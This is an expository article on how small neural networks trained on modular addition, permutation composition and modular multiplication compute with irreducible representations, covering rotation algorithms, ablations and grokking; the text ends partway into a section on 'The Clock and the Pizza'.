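# Neural networks trained on group operations and the irreducible representations they compute with

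## Groups, irreducible representations and rank-one matrices

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which calculation a trained neural network performs by studying its weights. They can rarely do this completely for large language models, so some train very small networks on algebra exercises, chiefly adding two numbers modulo a fixed number p and composing two permutations. Every input has one right answer, and a century of mathematics provides a list of structures that a solution might use. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls algebra a "cleaner laboratory" than the study of when a chat model refuses a request, because refusals have no single ground truth.

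Adding numbers modulo p and composing permutations are both group operations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that small networks perform all such operations by turning each group element into a matrix and multiplying the matrices. These matrices come from the group's irreducible representations, and following the argument requires some group theory and a little linear algebra.

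### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements a and b into an element ab of the same set. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). The set must contain an identity e, with ae = ea = a for every element a, and every a must have an inverse a⁻¹ with aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e. For example, the integers 0 to 11 form a group under addition modulo 12, the arithmetic of a clock face. In this group, 9 + 5 = 2, the identity is 0, and the inverse of 5 is 7 because 5 + 7 = 0. For any positive integer p, the integers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p, called the cyclic group of order p.

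The six permutations of three objects form the group S3. Let s swap whatever is in the first two places of a row, and let t swap whatever is in the last two. We read products from right to left, so ts means "first s, then t". It turns ABC into BAC and then into BCA, while st turns ABC into ACB and then into CAB. Order therefore matters in S3, unlike in addition on the clock, where 9 + 5 and 5 + 9 give the same result. S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, works in the same way and is the main example of a group in which order matters.

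A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. On the clock, the numbers {0, 3, 6, 9} form a subgroup. Adding 1 to each of them gives {1, 4, 7, 10}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5, 8, 11}. These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup. A coset is the set obtained by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element using the group operation, which here is addition. The cosets of a subgroup all have the same size, and they cover the whole group without overlap.

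In S3, multiplying a subgroup by a fixed element on the left can give a different set from multiplying it on the right. For example, H = {e, s} contains the two permutations that leave C in third place. The left coset tH = {t, ts} yields the rows ACB and BCA, which have C in second place. The right coset Ht = {t, st} yields ACB and CAB, which have B in third place. So a left coset of H contains the permutations that send C to a given place, and a right coset contains those that bring a given object into third place. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, based a rival account of the permutation networks on such cosets.

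For some subgroups, the left and right cosets are the same. Any permutation can be written as a product of swaps in different ways, but the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, and the permutation is called even or odd accordingly. The 60 even permutations in S5 form such a subgroup, whose only other coset, left or right, is the set of 60 odd permutations.

### Representations and characters

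A representation of a group is a rule ρ that assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Combining elements then becomes multiplying matrices. The size d of the matrices is the dimension of the representation. (Machine learning uses the same word for a network's internal encoding of its input, which is a different thing.)

An obvious way to represent a permutation is as a matrix with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, which shuffles the coordinates of a vector as the permutation shuffles the objects. Stander and colleagues use the 3 × 3 matrices of S3 to show how such a representation can break up. All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged because its coordinates are equal. They also map the plane of vectors whose coordinates add up to zero onto itself. The three-dimensional representation therefore splits into a one-dimensional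 piece, in which every vector stays fixed, and a two-dimensional piece.

That plane cannot be split further, because no line in it is mapped to itself by all six shuffles. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is a representation in which no smaller subspace, apart from the zero vector, is mapped to itself by every matrix. By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group is a sum of irreps, which means that in a suitable basis all its matrices are block-diagonal with the same pattern of blocks, one for each irrep.

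The character of a representation, written χ(g), is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of its diagonal entries. It does not depend on the choice of basis. It equals d at the identity element and is no larger at any other element. This is because some power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix, so all d eigenvalues of ρ(g) lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, and they add up to d only if each is 1. For permutation matrices, the trace counts the objects that stay in place. Removing the one-dimensional piece subtracts 1, which leaves S5 with a four-dimensional irrep whose character is 4 at the identity, 2 at a single swap and −1 at any permutation that moves all five objects. A function that peaks at the identity is useful for scoring answers, since abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab.

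### Why a rotation does not split

For addition modulo p, the important irreps are rotations of a plane. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let the number a turn the plane by the angle θ = 2πka/p:

```
ρₖ(a)  =  [ cos θ   −sin θ ]
          [ sin θ    cos θ ]
```

Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b is the same as turning by the angle for a + b, so these rotations form a representation. On the clock, k = 1 gives the motion of the hour hand, which turns 30 degrees each hour. With k = 2, the hand turns 60 degrees each hour and goes round twice in twelve hours.

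Splitting the plane into two separate coordinates would require a line through the origin that every rotation maps to itself. No such line exists, because a rotation moves every line through the origin unless its angle is a multiple of 180 degrees. The same obstacle appears in the arithmetic, where the cosine of one hour is not enough to find the cosine of the next. Hours 2 and 10 both have cosine 0.5, but one hour later, at 3 and 11 o'clock, the cosines are 0 and about 0.87. The sine is also needed, by the angle addition formula: cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

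The frequencies k and p − k give the same irrep up to a reflection of the axes. If p is odd, the group therefore has (p − 1)/2 different rotation irreps (56 for p = 113) and the trivial irrep, which sends every number to 1. If p is even, the group has a second one-dimensional irrep, which sends even numbers to 1 and odd numbers to −1.

All of this holds for real numbers. With complex numbers, the plane does split into two lines, on which a acts as multiplication by cos θ + i sin θ and by cos θ − i sin θ. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists twelve one-dimensional irreps for addition modulo 12. But the weights of these networks are real, and in a real-valued function the coefficients of the two lines are complex conjugates, so neither line occurs without the other and the smallest self-contained piece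 is the plane.

### The irreps of S5 and the functions on a group

S5 has seven irreps. The names in the table are close to those that Chughtai and colleagues use.

| Irrep | Dimension d | d² | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | sends every permutation to 1 |
| sign | 1 | 1 | sends even permutations to 1, odd ones to −1 |
| standard | 4 | 16 | permutation matrices without their trivial piece |
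| standard ⊗ sign | 4 | 16 | the standard matrices times the sign |
| 5a | 5 | 25 | an irrep of dimension five |
| 5b | 5 | 25 | 5a times the sign |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | the largest irrep; multiplying it by the sign gives it back in another basis |

The squares of the dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, the number of elements in the group. This equality holds for every finite group, and the reason for it matters for interpreting a network's weights.

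A function on S5 assigns a number to each of the 120 permutations, so these functions form a 120-dimensional space. For an irrep ρ of dimension d, each entry ρ(g)ᵢⱼ of the d × d matrix is a function of g, which gives d² functions. Their linear combinations are the functions f(g) = tr(Aρ(g)), where A is any d × d matrix of coefficients. As He and colleagues recall from the standard theory, the entries of all the irreps together, each multiplied by √d, form an orthonormal basis of the functions on the group. (The inner product of two functions is the average over the group of one times the complex conjugate of the other.) A basis of a 120-dimensional space has 120 members, so the squares of the irreps' dimensions sum to 120. For S3, whose irreps have dimensions 1, 1 and 2, the sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

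Chughtai and colleagues note that the sum-of-squares rule fails for cyclic groups over the real numbers. A real two-dimensional irrep of a cyclic group consists of rotation matrices, whose four entries contain only two different functions up to sign, a cosine and a sine. It therefore fills two dimensions of the function space, not four. Counting functions still gives the right total for addition modulo 12, where two one-dimensional irreps and five two-dimensional ones make 1 + 1 + 5 × 2 = 12.

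Functions that come from different irreps are orthogonal. Any list of weights indexed by group elements therefore splits uniquely into one part for each irrep, and the squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. This lets us measure the percentage of the weights that lies in a given irrep. For random weights, that percentage is on average d² divided by the size of the group, which is about 13% for the standard irrep and 30% for the six-dimensional one. A share far above this in a trained network needs an explanation.

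The group does not determine the coordinates within a single irrep. For any invertible matrix Q, the matrices Qρ(g)Q⁻¹ are the same irrep in other coordinates. Changing coordinates preserves the character and the block of d² functions as a whole, but changes the individual entries. In the plane of one frequency, turning the axes by an angle φ replaces cos θ and sin θ by cos(θ − φ) and sin(θ − φ), and every choice of φ is equally valid. A neuron whose weights follow a cosine wave at this frequency has such an offset, called its phase.

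### The task and the network

In all the experiments, the network receives two group elements a and b and must predict their product ab. Each input is a one-hot vector, which has one entry per group element, with a 1 at the position of the input element and 0 elsewhere. An embedding, which is a matrix of trained weights, maps each one-hot vector to a shorter or longer vector. A hidden layer processes the two resulting vectors, and a final matrix, the unembedding, produces a score, called a logit, for each group element as the answer. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

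A neuron is one unit of the hidden layer. Its preactivation is the weighted sum of its inputs. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps a positive preactivation and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

In the version by Chughtai and colleagues for S5, each embedding has 256 numbers, the two embeddings together feed 128 neurons, and the unembedding yields 120 logits. No nonlinear step comes between embedding and hidden layer, so the two matrices can be multiplied into one. What is left for each neuron m is three lists of 120 weights, in other words three functions on the group: lₘ for the left input, rₘ for the right input and wₘ for the output. The whole network is then

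logit(c) = Σₘ wₘ(c) · ReLU(lₘ(a) + rₘ(b)).

The algebra applies here because each of the three functions has a component in every irrep. The difficulty is that the preactivation in the formula only adds a contribution from a to a contribution from b, while ρ(a)ρ(b) requires products, which could arise only in the ReLU.

Chughtai et al. trained on 40% of the table of 14,400 products and tested on the rest. Training ran for 250,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. Stander et al. repeated this set-up in 128 runs on S5. He et al. keep the layout but square the preactivation instead of applying a ReLU. They also train on the complete table, which suits proofs better but leaves no products for testing. The experiments on addition modulo 113, which is the same kind of task, use a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks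 behind language models.

Networks trained on part of the table often show grokking, which means they fit the training examples early but fail on the others for a long time before improving rather suddenly. In the main S5 run of Chughtai and colleagues, the network had memorised its training examples after about 2,000 epochs, but the test loss dropped sharply only between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, found that memorisation came first in all 179 runs that grokked. Interpretability researchers like grokked networks because their final weights tend to be clean.

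### Rank and rank-one components

The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space of its outputs, which equals the maximum number of linearly independent columns. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are nonzero vectors, and its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. It maps a vector x to (vᵀx)u, so the output is always a multiple of u and depends only on the component of x along v. A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r rank-one matrices, called rank-one components, but not as a sum of fewer.

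The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to find such a sum. It writes a matrix as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the directions u are perpendicular to one another, the directions v are too, all have length 1, and the singular values σ are positive numbers in descending order. For example:

```
[ 2  1 ]     [ 1.5  1.5 ]     [  0.5  −0.5 ]
[ 1  2 ]  =  [ 1.5  1.5 ]  +  [ −0.5   0.5 ]
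```

The first component reads and writes the direction (1, 1)/√2 with singular value 3. The second does the same for (1, −1)/√2 with singular value 1. The matrix therefore stretches one diagonal of the plane threefold and leaves the other unchanged, which is easier to see from the decomposition than from the four entries. The matrix can also be written as other sums of rank-one matrices, such as the first column with zeros beside it plus the second column with zeros beside it. The SVD is the sum with perpendicular directions, but those directions are not unique when singular values are equal, as they are for any rotation.

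Every matrix ρ(g) in an irrep of dimension d is invertible and so has rank d. If d is more than 1, no rank-one matrix can represent a group element in that irrep. Yet individual neurons seem to use rank-one matrices. He and colleagues prove, for squared activations and an approximation to the training loss, that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep (with its complex conjugate, where the two differ), and that the coefficient matrices A of its three weight functions all end up with rank one. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) likewise constructs networks for arbitrary finite groups from rank-one matrices inside each irrep. The full matrix product appears only in the sum over many neurons.

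An irrep circuit is all the weights and neurons of a network that compute with one irrep. For the standard irrep of S5, we can describe the circuit as a single calculation with 4 × 4 matrices, which does not depend on a basis and has a meaning in the group. We can also describe it as a list of rank-one components. Each component is simpler than the whole and closer to what a single neuron does, but the group does not determine its directions. This leaves the question of whether the unit of explanation is the irrep or its rank-one parts.

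## Addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer

Interpretability research on group operations began with addition modulo 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs for 40,000 epochs with weight decay. They then worked out from the transformer's weights that it adds by turning each number into a rotation of a plane and composing the rotations.

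The input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The embedding turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads copy information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, where a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes it. Each head splits nearly all its attention between a and b, in proportions that depend on the two inputs. A skip connection also carries the vector at the equals sign around the hidden layer, but removing it doesn't change the accuracy. The two matrices after the neurons therefore act as a single 113 × 512 matrix, here called the output map, which turns the neurons' activations into logits.

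### The rotation algorithm

Let ωₖ = 2πk/113, so that ωₖa is the angle by which a turns the plane of frequency k. The embedding works as a lookup table, and after training the entry for a holds cos ωₖa and sin ωₖa for a handful of frequencies. Attention and the hidden layer combine the entries for a and b by the addition formulas:

```
cos ωₖ(a+b)  =  cos ωₖa · cos ωₖb  −  sin ωₖa · sin ωₖb
sin ωₖ(a+b)  =  sin ωₖa · cos ωₖb  +  cos ωₖa · sin ωₖb
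```

The output map then scores every candidate answer c:

```
cos ωₖ(a+b) · cos ωₖc  +  sin ωₖ(a+b) · sin ωₖc  =  cos ωₖ(a+b−c)
```

This last step needs only fixed weights, because cos ωₖc and sin ωₖc are constants for a given c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113, and the logit is a weighted sum of the scores for all the frequencies the network uses. In matrix terms, the network rotates the plane by ωₖa, then by ωₖb, then back by ωₖc, and the score is half the trace of the resulting matrix. Chughtai and colleagues later restated the algorithm in this form for all groups.

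Attention provides some of the products in the addition formulas. Nanda and colleagues found that the share of attention a head gives to input a is close to 0.5 + α(cos ωₖa − cos ωₖb) + β(sin ωₖa − sin ωₖb), with a single frequency k for each head. The head multiplies this share by the cosines and sines it copies from a, which produces terms like sin ωₖa · cos ωₖb. Two of the four heads do this, for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both have frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so their products cancel and together they amplify the embedding.

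The remaining products have to come from the neurons. A curved function of a sum contains products, as in (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and the bend in the ReLU has a similar effect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several mechanisms that researchers have since found for how neurons combine these bends to perform the same task.

### An example with seven numbers

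If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each step turns the plane by 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so a has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and b has cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The addition formulas give −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for its sine, which are the coordinates of the number 2 on this circle.

Let the logit be 2 cos ωₖ(a+b−c), which is the character of the rotation by a + b − c. The scores are:

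| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.45 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Frequency 2 | −1.80 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Frequency 3 | 1.25 | −1.80 | 2 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores about 0.75 higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. Frequencies 2 and 3 each give it the same lead over a different pair of wrong answers. When the network adds all three frequencies, the right answer scores 6 and every wrong answer scores −1.

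For p = 113, one frequency is barely enough. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 2 and its neighbours score 2 cos(2π/113) ≈ 1.997, so the lead is only about 0.003. No other single frequency does better, because changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. A network with one frequency would have to multiply its logits by more than 3,000 to raise this lead to 10, which weight decay discourages.

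A few frequencies are enough to remove the near misses. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, but at frequency 35 its cosine is −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 has a high cosine at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but a negative one at frequency 52. The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 10 in the units of the table, and its closest rival, the answer off by 16, would score about 5.2.

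### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

To find the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding, which splits its weights into one part for each irrep of the group. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a notable share, and the later layers used five of these. The output map consists almost entirely of ten patterns over the candidates c, which are cos ωₖc and sin ωₖc for the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Each pattern corresponds to one direction in the space of neuron activations. Along that direction, the activations follow cos ωₖ(a+b) or sin ωₖ(a+b), as the algorithm requires, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. Most individual neurons also specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the cosines and sines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

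These percentages show that the description fits, but a network could contain these waves without relying on them. So the researchers also changed the trained network and measured its loss again. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
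| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines of a + b − c | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove these ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. The improvements in the middle rows are small in absolute terms, since the network was already right on almost every input, but they show that it needs nothing outside the five frequencies. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance of the logits, so the algorithm describes the network closely but not completely.

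The frequencies varied with the random seed. Four more runs with other seeds each ended with three or four frequencies, and the sets differed from run to run. Networks for the moduli 53 and 109 and networks with two layers used the same algorithm. The exceptions were networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. These also learned to add, but their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis. Sparsity also depended on the architecture. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer for addition modulo 97 had 98.5% of its embedding's energy in five frequencies (one of them frequency 0, the constant), while networks without attention had about 75%.

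### Why cosine and sine belong together

Each of the ten patterns in the output map, together with its direction in neuron space, is a rank-one component. The cosine component of frequency k reads the direction along which the activations follow cos ωₖ(a+b), and it writes the pattern cos ωₖc onto the logits. By itself it does not score answers correctly. With s = a + b, its contribution is

```
cos ωₖs · cos ωₖc  =  ½ cos ωₖ(s−c)  +  ½ cos ωₖ(s+c)
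```

The first term is half the desired score. The second term peaks at c = −s, which is wrong unless s is 0. The sine component contributes ½ cos ωₖ(s−c) − ½ cos ωₖ(s+c), so the unwanted terms cancel only when the network adds both components.

In the example with seven numbers, s is 2. If we keep only the cosine component of frequency 1, candidates 3 and 4 score highest, at 0.40 each, and the right answer, 2, scores 0.10. Even with the cosine components of all three frequencies, candidates 2 and 5 tie at 2.5 (the others score −1), because 5 is −2 modulo 7 and a cosine has the same value at a number and at its negative. Without sines, the embedding would also give 6 and 1 the same vector, as with hours 2 and 10 on the clock.

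Nanda and colleagues removed whole frequencies in their ablations, so this point rests on trigonometry. Separating the two halves of a frequency can also distort a measurement. Sivasankar scores a layer by how many of its neurons share the same strongest irrep. The two complex lines of a rotation plane are equally strong for a real-valued neuron, so if the measure ranks them separately, rounding errors decide which one the neuron counts towards. An artificial layer in which every neuron uses the same frequency should score 1, but it then scores only 0.52 on one test group and 0.58 on another. Merging the two lines into one entry brings the score back to 1.

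### Three phases of training

After identifying the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues tracked them through training with two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy appears flat. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant remain in the logits, and it measures how well the rotation algorithm already works without the rest of the network. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed from the logits, and it stays low as long as the network gets those examples right from memory.

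Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises the training examples. The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, and the restricted loss stays high. From then until epoch 9,400, the training and test losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. During this phase, the network switches from memorisation to rotations to compute its answers on the training examples, and its weights shrink. The test loss drops suddenly only in the third phase, which lasts until epoch 14,000, so the sudden improvement in grokking comes after most of the circuit has formed. The weights shrink faster during this phase and become much sparser in the Fourier basis, which Nanda and colleagues interpret as weight decay removing what is left of the memorised solution.

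*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) offers a reason why weight decay would favour the rotations. It argues that weight decay favours whichever circuit produces larger logits from weights of the same overall size. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional training example and a general one does not, so above some critical training-set size the general circuit should be more efficient. The paper's experiments confirmed two predictions of this theory. A network that had already grokked fell back to poor test accuracy when its training continued on a much smaller set, and a network trained on a set of about the critical size improved late and only partially, to 83% test accuracy in one case. The theory also fits the results for addition modulo 113, where training on 10% or 20% of the pairs produced no generalisation within 40,000 epochs, 30%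 to 50% produced grokking, and 60% or more produced generalisation without delay.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes grokking as a three-stage process, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that the final network does not use. These findings do not make it possible to forecast grokking. Computing the restricted and excluded losses requires the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues state that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Sivasankar's measure can be computed without the final frequencies, but the time at which it rises is only weakly correlated with the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18).

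### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Multiplication modulo a prime at first seemed to work differently from addition. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to multiply modulo 97. They found that the weights used all frequencies about equally, mostly through their cosines, rather than a sparse set like the five frequencies used for addition.

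Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the choice of Fourier basis. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime p form a cyclic group under multiplication, which means that they are all powers of a single number g. Modulo 7, for example, g can be 3, whose powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. The logarithms of 3 and 6 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, and 3⁴ equals 3 × 6 modulo 7, since both are 4. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabeled. A network that multiplies by rotations should have weights that are periodic in the discrete logarithm, and these weights look irregular when the numbers are in their usual order.

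Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture and settings as the addition network to multiply modulo 113, where 3 again generates the group, and analysed its weights with the numbers in their usual order and in order of their discrete logarithms. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the energy is spread over the frequencies, from 0 for a flat spectrum to nearly 1 for a single peak. It was 0.07 for the embedding in the usual order and 0.58 in logarithmic order, where the four frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out. In logarithmic order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at one frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

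Three of the four frequencies are rotations. The fourth, 56, is the one-dimensional irrep that sends the even powers of 3 to 1 and the odd powers to −1, because the group has 112 elements. Since 3⁵⁶ is −1 modulo 113, every even frequency gives c and −c the same score, so of the four only 47, which is odd, separates them.

The discrete logarithm also accounts for the earlier observations. A classical result on Gauss sums shows that the cosine and sine waves of a single frequency in the logarithm together contain all the ordinary non-constant frequencies with equal strength. Waves of even frequency in the logarithm contain only ordinary cosines, which would explain the preference for cosines if the networks of Furuta and colleagues used mostly even frequencies. In their transfer experiments, freezing the embedding from an addition network hindered learning to multiply. But when they froze the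 attention and hidden layers instead and trained only new embeddings and output weights, the network learned to multiply faster, as one would expect if the two tasks share an algorithm and differ in the labels.

Nguyen reports the same mechanism for ten primes and about 80% of random seeds, but reports no ablations, so the evidence is weaker than for addition. In a separate test of the basis, Sivasankar computed each neuron's average activation for every possible answer in 60 multiplication networks, then analysed these averages in logarithmic, usual and random order. In all 60 networks, a shared frequency appeared first in the logarithmic order. Part of this lead comes from using a fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher in that order. After a correction for this, the logarithmic order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each of the three primes.

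If the modulus is composite, removing zero no longer leaves a group under multiplication. Modulo 15, for example, 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 are both 12, so 3 has no inverse. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained transformers on 30% of the multiplication table for such moduli, chiefly 165 = 3 · 5 · 11, and measured their final accuracy on the complete table. They sort the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165, and each class is a group with its own identity. Modulo 15, the class with greatest common divisor 3 is {3, 6, 9, 12}. Its identity is 6, and 3 and 12 are inverses because 3 · 12 = 36 = 6. Chen and colleagues propose that the network first determines the class of the product and then uses characters to score the candidates within that class. In the five larger classes, a few frequencies hold 94% to 99% of the embedding's energy,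 though the class with greatest common divisor 11 has only seven frequencies, and four of them are counted. The characters explain between 71% and 99% of the variance of the logits, with the lowest value for the largest class, the 80 invertible numbers. Chen and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational. Their scheme also requires a modulus without repeated prime factors, since otherwise some classes contain no identity.

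## Modular addition with many neurons on one circle

The transformer for addition modulo 113 has 433 neurons that share five frequencies, or about 87 neurons for each rotation. The rotation algorithm describes what each group computes together. Within a group, a single neuron's weights for the inputs a and b follow the cosine waves cos(ωa + φ) and cos(ωb + ψ), where ω = 2πk/p and k is the neuron's frequency. Its output weight for a candidate answer c follows a third wave of the same frequency.

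A number a has two coordinates on the circle, cos ωa and sin ωa. Each neuron receives only one combination of them, cos(ωa + φ) = cos φ cos ωa − sin φ sin ωa. This is the position of a along a line through the centre, and the phase φ sets the line's direction. Different numbers can have the same position along a line, just as 2 and 10 are at the same height on a clock face, so the network needs several neurons with different phases to carry out one rotation.

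### Nine neurons that add exactly

The mechanism is easiest to derive if the neuron squares its preactivation. Let its output phase be φ + ψ. Its contribution to the logit of c is then

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ))² · cos(ωc + φ + ψ).

With A = ωa + φ and B = ωb + ψ, the square equals 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying each part by the output wave gives nine terms:

| Term | Cancels over |
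|---|---|
| ½ cos ω(a+b−c) | nothing |
| cos(ωc + φ + ψ) | φ or ψ |
| ¼ cos(ω(2a−c) + φ − ψ) | φ or ψ |
| ¼ cos(ω(2b−c) − φ + ψ) | φ or ψ |
| ¼ cos(ω(2a+c) + 3φ + ψ) | ψ |
| ¼ cos(ω(2b+c) + φ + 3ψ) | φ |
| ½ cos(ω(a+b+c) + 2φ + 2ψ) | φ or ψ |
| ½ cos(ω(a−b+c) + 2φ) | φ |
| ½ cos(ω(a−b−c) − 2ψ) | ψ |

The first term is half the score that the rotation algorithm needs, and it is the only one without a phase. The other terms cancel if there are nine neurons, one for each pair of phases φ and ψ chosen from 0°, 120° and 240°. Cosines at three equally spaced angles add up to zero, so a term containing φ or 2φ cancels over the three values of φ. A term containing 3φ is the same for all three values, because each step of 120° becomes a full turn, but it also contains ψ once and so cancels over the three values of ψ. The same holds with φ and ψ exchanged. The nine neurons therefore add up to 4.5 cos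 ω(a+b−c). Two opposite values for each phase would not be enough, because 2φ would then be the same angle for both.

We can check this with the earlier example, 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7 at frequency 1. The second column below lists what each neuron adds to the logit of the right answer, 2. The third column lists the same contributions after we turn every φ by 20° and every ψ by 50°, so that every output phase turns by 70°.

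| φ, ψ before turning | Contribution | After turning |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 0° | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0°, 120° | −0.21 | 0.84 |
| 0°, 240° | 3.41 | 1.39 |
| 120°, 0° | −0.36 | 0.77 |
| 120°, 120° | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 120°, 240° | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| 240°, 0° | 2.01 | 1.51 |
| 240°, 120° | −0.32 | −0.01 |
| 240°, 240° | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Sum before rounding | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The logit is the same even though all nine neurons have changed, and so are the other logits (2.81 for the neighbours 1 and 3, for example). This holds for any two offsets, because an offset only moves the starting point of three equally spaced angles. Changing φ amounts to choosing different axes in the plane of the irrep, and no axes are special to the group. The neuron with phases 0° and 240° supplies three quarters of the logit in one network and less than a third in the other, although the two networks compute the same function.

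Even the number of neurons can vary. Six are enough if φ runs over the multiples of 60° and ψ is always 4φ. The eight unwanted terms then contain φ multiplied by 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 or 13 (up to sign). None of these multipliers is divisible by six, so all eight terms cancel.

### When both inputs share a phase

Many networks use the same weights for both inputs, which is natural because a + b = b + a. The two phases are then equal, and two of the unwanted terms, ¼cos ω(2a−c) and ¼cos ω(2b−c), no longer contain a phase. No choice of phases can cancel them. Three neurons with equally spaced phases remove everything else, and each contributes on average

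½ cos ω(a+b−c) + ¼ cos ω(2a−c) + ¼ cos ω(2b−c)  =  cos²(ω(a−b)/2) · cos ω(a+b−c).

The score still peaks at the right answer when p is odd, but its height now depends on the distance between a and b. For 1 + 1 modulo 7, the three neurons give the right answer a logit of 3. For 3 + 6, that logit is only 0.15 because 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other on the circle of frequency 1.

Other frequencies make up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. For addition modulo 7, if we add the averages for all three frequencies, the right answer to 3 + 6 scores 1.25. The candidates 6 and 5, which are 2a and 2b, score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves this in general. When a network has all frequencies in equal strength and balanced phases, its logits are flat except for a peak at a + b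 and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. Once the weights are large enough, softmax gives the false peaks almost no probability.

The conditions of the proof come from experiments. The paper describes a network with 512 ReLU neurons trained on the complete addition table modulo 23. Each neuron had a single frequency, all 11 frequencies occurred, and the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle. The output phase was twice the input phase, as the formula above requires when φ = ψ.

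When the absolute value or the square replaced the ReLU in the trained network, with the weights unchanged, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, it fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. The ReLU can be written as ½x + ½|x|. Balanced phases cancel the contribution of ½x, so the output depends on the even part, ½|x|. This justifies using squares to study networks trained with ReLUs, at least for understanding the final mechanism.

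### The Clock and the Pizza

A factor that depends on a − b also appears in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), where Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued that transformers can learn two different algorithms for modular addition. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, so it just added the embeddings of a and b.

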